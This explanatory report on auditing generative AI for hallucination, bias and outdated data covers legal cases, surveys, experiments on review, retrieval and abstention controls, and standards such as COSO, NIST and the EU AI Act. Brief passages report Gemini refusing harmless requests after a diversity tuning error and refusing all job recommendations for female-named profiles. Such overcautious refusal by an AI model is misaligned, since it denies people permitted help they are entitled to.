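Companies can be liable for what their chatbots tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a bereaved passenger to book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give this discount after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

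The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough to apply to other cases. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, so an auditor shouldn't accept a correct page elsewhere on the site as a control on a chatbot's answers.

The case may not have involved generative AI. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The decision also doesn't settle whether the answer was invented or had once been the airline's policy.

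*Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known lawsuit over alleged bias in automated hiring, is still undecided. Job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. In June, Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) that a federal judge had refused to dismiss claims against the company. More than 15,000 people have joined a group claim about age. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse the wider class actions (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A hearing on the class actions is due in March 2027 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

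The disputed features compare résumés with job postings, measure how well an application fits, and bring past applicants to recruiters' attention. According to Workday's court filing, they match and rank people rather than write text, so the case offers little evidence about generative AI. It does show how hard it is to establish bias from outside. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, that two companies built the features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If that is right, a result for one employer may not hold for another.

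An applicant can't see bias in their own rejections. Suppose every application has a 5% chance of leading to an interview, regardless of the applicant's age or race. About 13% of people who apply for 40 jobs will get no interviews, and any of them might reasonably suspect discrimination. If one group's chance were 5% and another's were 4%, an auditor would need about 6,700 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The employer and the vendor may hold that many records, but a rejected applicant has only a few emails.

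### What organisations report when asked

Surveys can capture errors that never became public. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries. Of those whose organisations used AI, 51% said it had caused at least one negative consequence. Nearly a third reported consequences of inaccuracy. In 2025, EY asked a narrower group, 975 senior executives at large companies, about financial losses from AI-related risks. It reported that 99% of the companies had lost money and 64% had lost more than $1 million.

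EY's figure covers losses from any AI-related risk, including breaches of regulations, so it isn't the share of companies harmed by false output. McKinsey's figure for inaccuracy is closer to that, but a "consequence" could be anything from an embarrassing email to a lawsuit. Both firms sell advice on AI, and EY presented its results alongside the benefits of responsible AI governance, a service it offers. GPTZero says it has found hallucinated citations in EY's research.

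Neither survey measured outputs. Executives can report only the errors that someone noticed and told them about, so a company that starts checking its AI properly may report more inaccuracy than one that never checks. If a manager tells an auditor that there have been no incidents, the auditor should ask how the organisation would have detected one.

### Why the record is lopsided

Invented references dominate the public cases because they are easy to prove. A reader can search for a title and find nothing, without knowing the subject or having access to the AI system. This lets researchers check references on a scale that would be impossible for judging whether summaries are fair. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that there were at least 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

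The invented references in Yin's study also disproportionately credited men and already prominent scholars, a bias that no single paper would have revealed.

Outdated statements are also hard to spot, in their case because they look like ordinary carelessness. KPMG's report contains two likely examples. GPTZero notes that the report's user numbers for Doctolib, a medical booking service, seem to date from 2022, and that it describes a French railway app that was replaced at about that time. GPTZero recorded the sources for both as partly supporting the claim, and press coverage concentrated on the fabrications. In law, Hicks explains, anyone can look up a fake case for free, but finding out that a real one has been overturned usually takes a citator, a tool that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. Commercial citators require a paid subscription.

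The share of each risk in a collection of cases depends on how the cases were noticed and reported. Suppose AI produces 100 hallucinated references, 100 outdated statements and 100 biased decisions. If people notice and report 30% of the hallucinated references, 5% of the outdated statements and 1% of the biased decisions, the record will contain 36 cases, 30 of them hallucinated references. Hallucination will make up 83% of the record although it was a third of the errors.

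Hallucination's share of recorded AI incidents depends on what a collection includes. Charlotin's database consists almost entirely of hallucinations because it was designed to record them. A vendor that also counts deepfakes, fraud and driverless car crashes as AI incidents could find that hallucinations make up less than a tenth of its total, even if the number of hallucinations were unchanged. Before using such a percentage, an auditor needs to know what counted as an incident, where the collectors looked, and whether multiple reports of one event were counted separately.

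The same incident can also appear under different years in a chart, depending on which date the chart uses. The AI Incident Database dates the KPMG case to October 2025, when the report came out, but GPTZero published its findings in June 2026 and the database added its entry at the end of that month.

An organisation's complaints log over-represents errors that users notice. If a benefits assistant tells an applicant to fill in a form that doesn't exist, the applicant will search for it and then call the office. An applicant who is given last year's income limit has no reason to complain if they don't know the limit has changed. An auditor can use the log to choose test questions, but needs a random sample of answers to find outdated limits and paired tests to find bias.

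## Experiments on the controls meant to catch errors

Deloitte had review procedures, but citations of invented books still reached its client. An auditor therefore needs to know both whether a control exists and how many errors it catches. Experiments on four common controls (human review, retrieval, abstention and instructions against bias) give some idea of which errors each one misses and which new ones it can cause.

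### Reviewing biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct biased hiring advice from AI. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's advice, which let them set its bias. The 528 participants completed 1,526 usable rounds. The results below are for well-paid jobs.

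| Simulated advice | Advice favouring White candidates | People favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Entirely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Entirely biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even those who called the advice poor followed it. When the advice entirely favoured the other group over White candidates, their chance of preferring White candidates for well-paid jobs fell by about 45 percentage points.

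The participants were not professional recruiters, and they could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate, because the four main candidates were equally good. Some may have used it as a tie-breaker. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of what happens when biased advice marks down the better candidate. But it does show how reviewing one case at a time can miss bias. A shortlist of two good White candidates and one good Black candidate contains no visible mistake, and the bias appears only when somebody tallies the results of many shortlists.

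Little helped the participants make better choices. Some first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links groups with ideas such as high status. This seemed to make them choose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI made no clear difference.

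Recruiters doing their normal work had more success in Kaya and Bogers' *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. A model ranked candidates for each vacancy but didn't write text, and recruiters could use its list or ignore it. Where they used it, a woman in the database was 0.71 times as likely as a man to be ranked near the top. The ratio rose to 0.79 for the candidates recruiters chose from the list, and to 0.85 when the candidates they found through later searches were added. Where recruiters ignored the list, the ratio was 0.81.

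Review therefore narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Recruiters decided when to use the list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others in other ways. The ratio also doesn't separate bias from differences in the jobs that suited men and women. Jobindex's recruiters may have had a better result because they could search for alternatives. They looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy, while the participants in the experiment had five.

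### Reviewing false advice

False advice should be easier to correct than biased advice, because the mistake can be visible in a single case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors on three of the cases.

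About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI's advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given the faulty version scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. That average includes three cases with sound advice. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the loss on the faulty ones was about 28 points. All the doctors had 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether training helps, but it does show that 20 hours is not enough to rely on. It also can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

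Reviewing a draft reply is closer to what a benefits caseworker does. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and planted errors in 4 of the drafts (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*). Between 13 and 15 doctors did not adequately address the errors (epocrates), and all but one sent at least one faulty reply (Medical Economics).

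If the caseworkers in the earlier example did no better, they would catch 13 to 18 of the 50 wrong letters each month instead of 40, and the residual risk would be over 3% instead of 1%. They could catch more than that, because an income limit is easier to check than medical advice. They could also catch fewer, because errors would be rarer than in the experiment and the caseworkers might stop looking for them.

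Researchers have tried several ways to improve detection.

Experience helps reviewers somewhat in resisting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

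Explanations may not help people catch AI errors, and more time may help less than managers expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, time pressure didn't make people accept wrong AI output more often. It may have made the resulting errors worse, but there were too few such errors to be sure.

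Warning doctors about the particular case looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training advice that contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from other families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this half scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effects of the two additions. People inserted the errors, so other models may have found them easier to spot than errors a model makes naturally. Models can also share errors, as Churilov found with software packages, so all three might have approved the same mistake.

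Reviewers also need to look at the source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts about company accounts and limited how many lines of the accounts it could look up. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These detection rates don't apply to human reviewers, but the study's method for deciding when to check does. It counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% (27/600) of drafts were faulty. If checking a benefits letter takes 4 minutes and correcting a wrong one later takes 120, the threshold is 3.3%. If 5% of letters are wrong, checking them all is worthwhile even without counting the harm to applicants.

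### A second model as the reviewer

Organisations that can't afford to have people read every output often use an automated grader. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight grader designs on clinical notes with planted errors. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the graders scored it below a clean copy in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

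The controls did worse without a clean copy for comparison. Two designs that gave a yes or no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of perfect notes. Two redesigned methods caught 25% and 37% of notes with omissions, with false alarm rates of 3% and 6%. One of these methods lists the facts in the consultation and then checks the note for each. The researchers set the thresholds for both redesigned methods after seeing results, so the figures may slightly overstate their performance.

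This weakness matters for bias as well as accuracy, because such graders could easily miss omissions like those in Gemma's summaries of women's care records.

Auditors can themselves rely too much on AI. In Park, Barreto and colleagues' *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), AI assistance helped 71 auditors provoke failures in 14.2% of attempts instead of 4.0%, but the auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change.

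### Retrieval

Retrieval reduces invention by replacing recall with reading. A model that has never learned a county's income limit can copy it from a table.

Retrieval improves accuracy most for weaker models and unfamiliar facts. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a retrieval system for dermatology and tested it on case reports published after the models' training cutoffs. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 60.2% for Gemma 3, but only from 77.1% to 80.5% for GPT-5. These figures cover only the 437 of 998 questions for which the system classified the retrieved evidence as sufficient. An organisation would still have to decide how its assistant should handle questions like the other 56%.

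The search can still miss the right passage, or return two versions of the same rule and rank the old one first. The model can ignore the right passage even when the search finds it, or cite a source that doesn't support its answer. In the dermatology study, doctors judged that only 60.6% of the cited sources supported the answers they were cited for.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the harm that outdated documents cause. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, wrote questions about those facts, and loaded both old and current versions of the articles into a search engine. An ordinary search returned a current document in its first five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. It matched documents by topic without distinguishing current versions from outdated ones.

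Giving newer documents more weight removed the outdated document for 389 of every 1,000 questions, but it also removed the current one for 168. After the change, outdated documents appeared for 50% of questions and current ones for only 70%.

They then gave three models a current passage and two irrelevant ones, and repeated the test with one outdated passage added. The prompt stated today's date and when each document had last changed, and told the model to prefer the latest information.

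| Model | Correct, without the old passage | Correct, with it | False or misleading, without it | False or misleading, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

One outdated passage at least tripled the rate of false answers, even though the correct passage was there too. The order of the passages also mattered, and an order that helped one model could hurt another. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 42% of the time when the current one came first and 70% when it came last.

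These models are from 2024, and current ones may handle conflicting versions better. The documents reasonably resemble a benefits office's, though, since last year's table of limits looks almost identical to this year's. An auditor can ask the same questions with only the old table in the document store, then only the new one, then both, then neither.

Deleting old tables is the simplest fix, but some questions can't be answered without them. An applicant who appeals in November against an August decision needs the limits that applied in August. A safer method is to record when each document was in force and search only the documents in force on the relevant date. This depends on somebody entering the dates correctly, which an auditor can check on a sample.

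Showing sources can also weaken human review. In the dermatology study, 46 doctors answered questions alone and then again after seeing the system's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

Doctors mostly made the harmful changes when a citation seemed to support the system's wrong answer. In cases where the doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases with such a citation and 23 of 25 without one. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. The questions with misleading citations may have been harder, or doctors who already believed the system may have read its sources more generously. But the difference is large enough that an auditor who plants errors to test reviewers should support some of those errors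 with plausible, real citations.

### Abstention and confidence thresholds

An organisation can tell a model to abstain when it lacks evidence, or use software to block answers that look unreliable. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared these controls on 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. Only ten of the questions had an answer in the supplied text. For the other 40, the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, so the right response was to abstain.

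Without any control, the models gave false answers to between 30% and 50% of all questions. An instruction to abstain cut this to between 0% and 6%. With that instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions, but with so few questions, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

The blocking software calculated three scores from 0 to 1: how often three answers agreed (A), how similar the answer stayed when the question was reworded (P), and how many of its words appeared in the supplied text (C). It blocked an answer if the support deficit was above 0.55:

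support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

The check blocked no answerable questions, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still gave false answers to 70% of the questions with contradictory sources because they consistently relied on one source. These answers scored at least 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for rewording and 0.26 for overlap with the text. Even those minimum scores give a deficit of 0.54, just below the threshold, so the check did not block them. If a benefits office stores both an old and a current SNAP table, this kind of check will pass the old limit as long as the model chooses it consistently.

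Using the instruction and the software together cut false answers to between 0% and 4%, but the unnecessary refusals remained. The stricter a control is, the more right answers it usually prevents for each wrong one.

| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Lenient | 850 | 50 | 100 |
| Strict | 685 | 15 | 300 |

The lenient threshold loses one right answer for each wrong answer it prevents. Moving to the strict one loses 165 right answers to prevent 35 wrong ones, or nearly five for each. That may be worthwhile for a letter refusing benefits, where a wrong answer can make a family lose its food money, but not for a question about opening hours. The choice also depends on what happens to the 300 people, who lose little if the assistant passes them to a caseworker who replies the same day.

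A model may refuse requests from some groups more often than others, but there is little evidence on this. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites a study in which Gemini refused to recommend any jobs for profiles with female names. With no recommendations for those profiles, it would have been impossible to measure a gender gap in quality.

A threshold can have a similar effect even if it doesn't mention a group. The overlap score in Hintsanen's formula counts shared words, so an answer in Spanish drawn from an English manual would score close to zero. If an English answer scores 0.67, 0.6 and 0.5, its deficit is 0.41, so the applicant sees it. The same answer in Spanish, with an overlap of zero, has a deficit of 0.58, so the software blocks it. Nobody has shown that this happens in a real deployment, but an auditor can check by counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately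 for each language.

### Instructions and training against bias

Telling a model not to discriminate is easy, but it is weak evidence that the model doesn't. Such instructions did not prevent the hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured, or change the pattern that Gaebler and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5. They may still help in some deployments, so an auditor should run the paired test with and without the instruction. If the instruction makes no difference, the organisation shouldn't list it as a control.

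Hiding names is more reliable against bias that depends on the name itself, but other details can still reveal the group. Hiding names can also make bias harder to measure. Jobindex stopped asking new applicants for their gender in 2021 and hid names and photos from recruiters. When Kaya and Bogers measured the gender gap, they inferred gender from first names for 36% of the CVs and couldn't determine it for another 23%. An organisation can avoid this by keeping the information where auditors can see it but recruiters and the model can't.

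Karvonen and Marks edited the model's internal values, which worked better than instructions, but an organisation that rents its model can't do this. It could instead have the model score each application several times under names from different groups and use the average. The applicant's own name then can't affect the score, apart from random variation. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, not an experiment. Averaging also multiplies the cost and leaves every other clue to the applicant's group in the application.

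A bias correction can produce falsehoods. In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and some of the results showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

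Text deployments can make the same mistake, because the right answer sometimes depends on a group trait. Under federal SNAP rules, a household with a member who is at least 60 or has a disability doesn't have to pass the gross income test. An assistant that obeys an instruction to ignore age and disability could wrongly tell such a household that it earns too much. The auditor's test set therefore needs both cases where the trait should change the answer and cases where it shouldn't.

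### Testing the controls together

Organisations usually combine controls, but the controls' catch rates can't just be added together. If software catches 60% of wrong letters and caseworkers catch 30% of those they see, together they catch 72%, provided they miss different things. If both compare letters with the same outdated table, they miss the same errors and the second check adds very little. The auditor should therefore send planted errors through the whole process as well as testing each control alone. The results from Facchini suggest that the auditor also needs to repeat these tests over time.

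| Control | What it can lower | What it can raise | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | False and outdated statements that the reviewer can check | Bias, if reviewers scrutinise some groups' cases more | Plant errors, some with convincing citations; compare corrections by type of error and group |
| Automated grader | Added or altered facts | False alarms, and misplaced confidence in incomplete text | Delete known facts from good drafts, and include clean drafts |
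| Retrieval | Invented figures, and outdated ones if the store is current | Outdated answers if old versions remain; trust in wrong answers that cite a source | Ask the same questions with the old document, the new one, both and neither |
| Abstention | False answers | Unanswered questions, possibly more for some groups | Count right, wrong and declined answers for each group; include contradictory sources |
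| Instruction against bias | Some differences between groups | False answers where the trait matters | Run paired tests with and without it; add cases where the trait should change the answer |
| Hiding names | Bias that depends on the name | Difficulty of measuring the bias that remains | Compare outcomes for real groups, using records kept apart from the decision |

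## Standards and laws, and the audits made under them

A test with planted errors might show that caseworkers catch 40 of 50 wrong letters. To decide whether that is good enough, an auditor needs criteria, meaning the rules, targets or good practice to compare the result with. For generative AI, these come from professional bodies, standards organisations and lawmakers. Most of these criteria cover bias and false statements better than outdated data, and few set a number that a deployment must reach.

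### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO published its guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance applies COSO's 2013 framework for internal control to generative AI. The framework has five components: the control environment (who is responsible for what), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring.

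COSO sorts uses of generative AI by what the system does, because product names change too often. It describes eight types.

| Type of use | Example | A risk | A control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Taking details from customers' emails | Fields read wrongly | People check low-confidence fields |
| Data transformation and integration | Giving products from several online shops the same categories | Mapping errors that nobody notices | Compare the data before and after |
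| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Processing insurance claims | Misclassified transactions | Redo some of the work by hand |
| Workflow orchestration | An agent that runs reconciliations and assigns follow-up tasks | Policy applied wrongly | Simulate changes before they go live |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Predicting customer demand | Fabricated content or outdated sources | Require citations; compare forecasts with results |
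| AI-powered monitoring | Watching sensor data for equipment faults | Missed problems and false alarms | Test detection on past cases |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Condensing new privacy rules | Stale or missing sources | Check that sources are current and complete |
| Human–AI collaboration | Writing code that a programmer reviews | Too much trust in unverified output | Verify output before it enters official records |

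(In the appendix with the detailed profiles, human–AI collaboration appears by mistake under the heading for knowledge retrieval.)

Most deployments combine several types. A benefits assistant that answers from a manual combines knowledge retrieval with human–AI collaboration. If it can also file an application, the risks of workflow orchestration apply too.

COSO's advice to treat outputs as claims means checking them against evidence before acting on them, with more human checking where the risk is higher. In one example, an accounting agent posts an entry automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. All other entries go to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then check a sample of entries. Like other confidence checks, this one would miss an outdated income limit that the model gives with high confidence.

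COSO covers outdated data better than the other criteria described here. In another of its examples, a marketing team uses AI to summarise competitors' product launches. One data source stops updating, and the AI keeps producing summaries that omit a major competitor's new product. The team adds a backup source, human review and automatic checks that each source is current. A benefits manual issued as one PDF a year has no feed to monitor, so the equivalent check is to compare the dates on its tables with today's date.

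The guidance is vaguer about bias. It tells organisations to monitor fairness "where applicable" and suggests setting tolerances for bias, but it specifies no test or numerical tolerance. An organisation could choose a paired test, a comparison of real outcomes or a score for tone, and these can give different results. An auditor should therefore ask which measure and tolerance the managers chose, and when they chose them.

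### Reliance, validation and records

COSO also defines an organisation as relying on AI when its managers depend on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. The definition applies only to controls over financial reporting, but it is useful elsewhere.

In COSO's example, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents. The organisation is relying on the AI if a manager approves the entries after looking only at its output, but not if the person responsible for the control redoes the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review. Similarly, a caseworker at a benefits office who reads an AI-drafted letter and finds it convincing is relying on the AI for the income limit unless they look it up in the current federal table.

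When an organization relies on generative AI output, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for other financial controls. The organization should record the prompt, settings and model version, explain the size and choice of any sample, and record how staff resolved exceptions. COSO accepts less evidence when the organization does not rely on the output.

Checking a sample is a weak reason to demand less evidence. Suppose 5% of an office's 1,000 letters are wrong and a supervisor rechecks 20 at random. More than a third of the time, the sample will contain no wrong letters. The office would still depend on the AI for the other 980, however it described the arrangement.

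COSO lists five ways to validate AI controls. The list does not cover how each one might fail on outdated data, but the evidence on models and controls suggests some possible failures.

| Approach | What it involves | How last year's income limit could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Anything from redoing every output to checking a sample of exceptions | The reviewer sees only outputs that the software flagged, or uses the old table |
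| Performance testing | Running test cases, including unusual ones, to measure accuracy and completeness | The answer key is out of date |
| Multi-model validation | Comparing outputs with those of other models or a fixed-rule program | The other models learned the same old limit |
| Data analytics monitoring | Watching outputs for anomalies or drift | The rule changes but the answers don't, so the monitor detects nothing |
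| Third-party validation | Independent review or certification | The review took place before the rule changed |

A fixed-rule program with the current table would catch the old limit every time, so it is the better comparison when a rule is simple enough to program. Performance testing can also detect bias if the test cases include paired inputs. The other approaches can miss bias when each output looks reasonable on its own.

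The records COSO recommends would also let an auditor trace an error such as the $1,696 limit in the Ohio case. They include prompts, inputs, outputs, source references, model and configuration versions, and any confidence scores. For uses with a significant impact, COSO adds system messages, parameters and plugins. The records should also show who approved each change and when. COSO calls the aim "traceability, not paperwork" and wants the amount of documentation to match the importance of the use.

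### Internal auditors, NIST and ISO

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, updated its AI auditing framework in September 2024. The IIA (2024) describes it as guidance on governance, management and internal audit, with a checklist that auditors should adapt to their organisation. The framework aims for "reasonable assurance", so a clean audit report does not guarantee that the system makes no mistakes.

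IIA Spain's *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes* offers more specific tests, in a work programme that pairs control objectives with audit procedures. For generative AI in critical processes, auditors check that the organisation documents and monitors the system's hallucination rate. For bias, they obtain the history of reviews and look for recurring biases. They also pick a past run at random and repeat it themselves.

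Repeating a run gives much better evidence than reading a procedure. But the programme covers all kinds of AI, and one repeat is not enough for a generative model because its answers vary between runs.

The programme's objective for bias is also too ambitious for its procedures. Auditors are expected to ensure that results are free of algorithmic bias, but the steps they follow are to review the system's objectives, compare results with them, and check that procedures exist for finding bias in historical data. None of these steps compares outputs between groups, so the audit could miss a model that favours one group by 6 points if the employer has well-written objectives and the required procedures.

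For data sources, IIA Spain asks for evidence of supervision and of approval for each change. This would catch an unapproved edit to the SNAP table, but it could easily miss an update that was due in October and never made, because there would be no change to approve. The auditor has to examine the changes staff have made and also check that the rules currently in force are in the document store.

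The IIA's *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors*, published in August 2026 according to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026), covers auditors' own use of AI and tells them to verify AI-generated content in workpapers and reports against authoritative sources. It uses "hallucination" for incorrect, outdated and fabricated outputs. An organisation that follows this usage could report a single hallucination rate without revealing that most of its errors come from old documents. Such errors are often the easiest to fix.

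The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary Generative AI Profile in 2024. According to FINOS's *NIST AI 600-1*, the profile covers twelve categories of risk, including harmful bias and homogenization (outputs becoming too alike). The categories also include confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination, which BABL AI's *NIST Releases New Framework to Address Risks of Generative AI* describes as generating false or misleading information. Outdated information has no category of its own, so one office might record an old income limit as confabulation and another as a data problem, which would make their totals hard to compare.

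ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Organisations can be certified as meeting it, but the certificate covers their management system, not the accuracy of a particular chatbot. Paul and Nandy point out that this standard and NIST's general risk framework specify what an organisation should do but deliberately leave the technical method open. A vendor's certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that somebody is responsible for assessing risks, but it does little to show that the assistant gives the right income limit.

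### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and some that decide who may receive public benefits. Two of its articles address bias and accuracy most directly.

The European Commission's *Article 10* covers the data used to train, validate and test a system. Providers must examine these data for possible biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The article lists updating only as one way to prepare data, alongside cleaning and labelling, and sets no maximum age for data. It also doesn't mention the documents that a deployment retrieves, so an old table in one of them could fall outside it.

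The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The system's instructions for use must declare its level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The article doesn't mention hallucination or define an appropriate level. The consistency requirement is the closest it comes to addressing outdated data. An assistant whose answers become wrong when the rules they describe change arguably does not perform consistently, even though nobody has changed the system.

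Paul and Nandy argue that lawmakers wrote these requirements with predictive AI in mind. A program that sorts loan applications into two classes has a clear accuracy rate, but a letter written by a program can be right about the amount, wrong about the deadline and misleading about the right to appeal. They propose that each organisation declare its own thresholds, justify them and save them with the test results. An auditor can then dispute the thresholds, which is impossible if "appropriate" is undefined.

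Paul and Nandy also describe how a system can get worse without triggering a new assessment. In their example, a team updates the documents behind an advisory chatbot, and its hallucination rate rises from 4% to 9%. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and the team doesn't think new documents count as one. Paul and Nandy propose software that compares a digital fingerprint of the document store with the one saved at the last assessment and requires new tests if they differ. This would catch the update in their example but not a failure to update the documents, so a benefits office would still need its yearly test on 1 October.

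The full set of 43 automated checks found everything that a manual expert audit found in two deployments, with about 75% less labour. This could lower the cost of audits, but two deployments is a small sample, and either method may have missed problems.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, changed the dates, so older guidance that gives August 2026 is wrong.

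| High-risk system | Date from which Articles 10 and 15 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, or safety components of them | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Such existing systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

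A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to meet these requirements. Until the requirements take effect, an auditor can use the articles as criteria if the organisation agrees, but should not report a shortfall as a breach.

The new regulation also helps with bias testing. Organisations need data on people's ethnicity or health to compare outcomes between groups, but data protection law restricts its use. Providers of high-risk systems could already use this data to test for bias in exceptional cases. The European Parliament and Council extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to bias testing of other AI systems, where using the data is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

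The four sets of criteria with specific provisions compare as follows.

| Criteria | Bias | Hallucination | Outdated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSO | Monitor fairness; no test named | Require citations and review; sample outputs for a hallucination rate | Check that sources are current |
| IIA Spain | Review the history of bias checks | Check that the organisation monitors a hallucination rate | Check supervision of data sources and approval of changes |
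| NIST's profile | A category of its own | A category of its own | No category of its own |
| EU AI Act | Examine data for bias and reduce it | Reach and declare an "appropriate" accuracy | Perform consistently; no limit on the age of data |

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is much narrower than the AI Act, but it requires specific numbers. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

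The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women for interviews, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of a selection rate. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them.

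American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.70 complies as long as it publishes the figure and meets the other requirements, although it may still face a discrimination claim.

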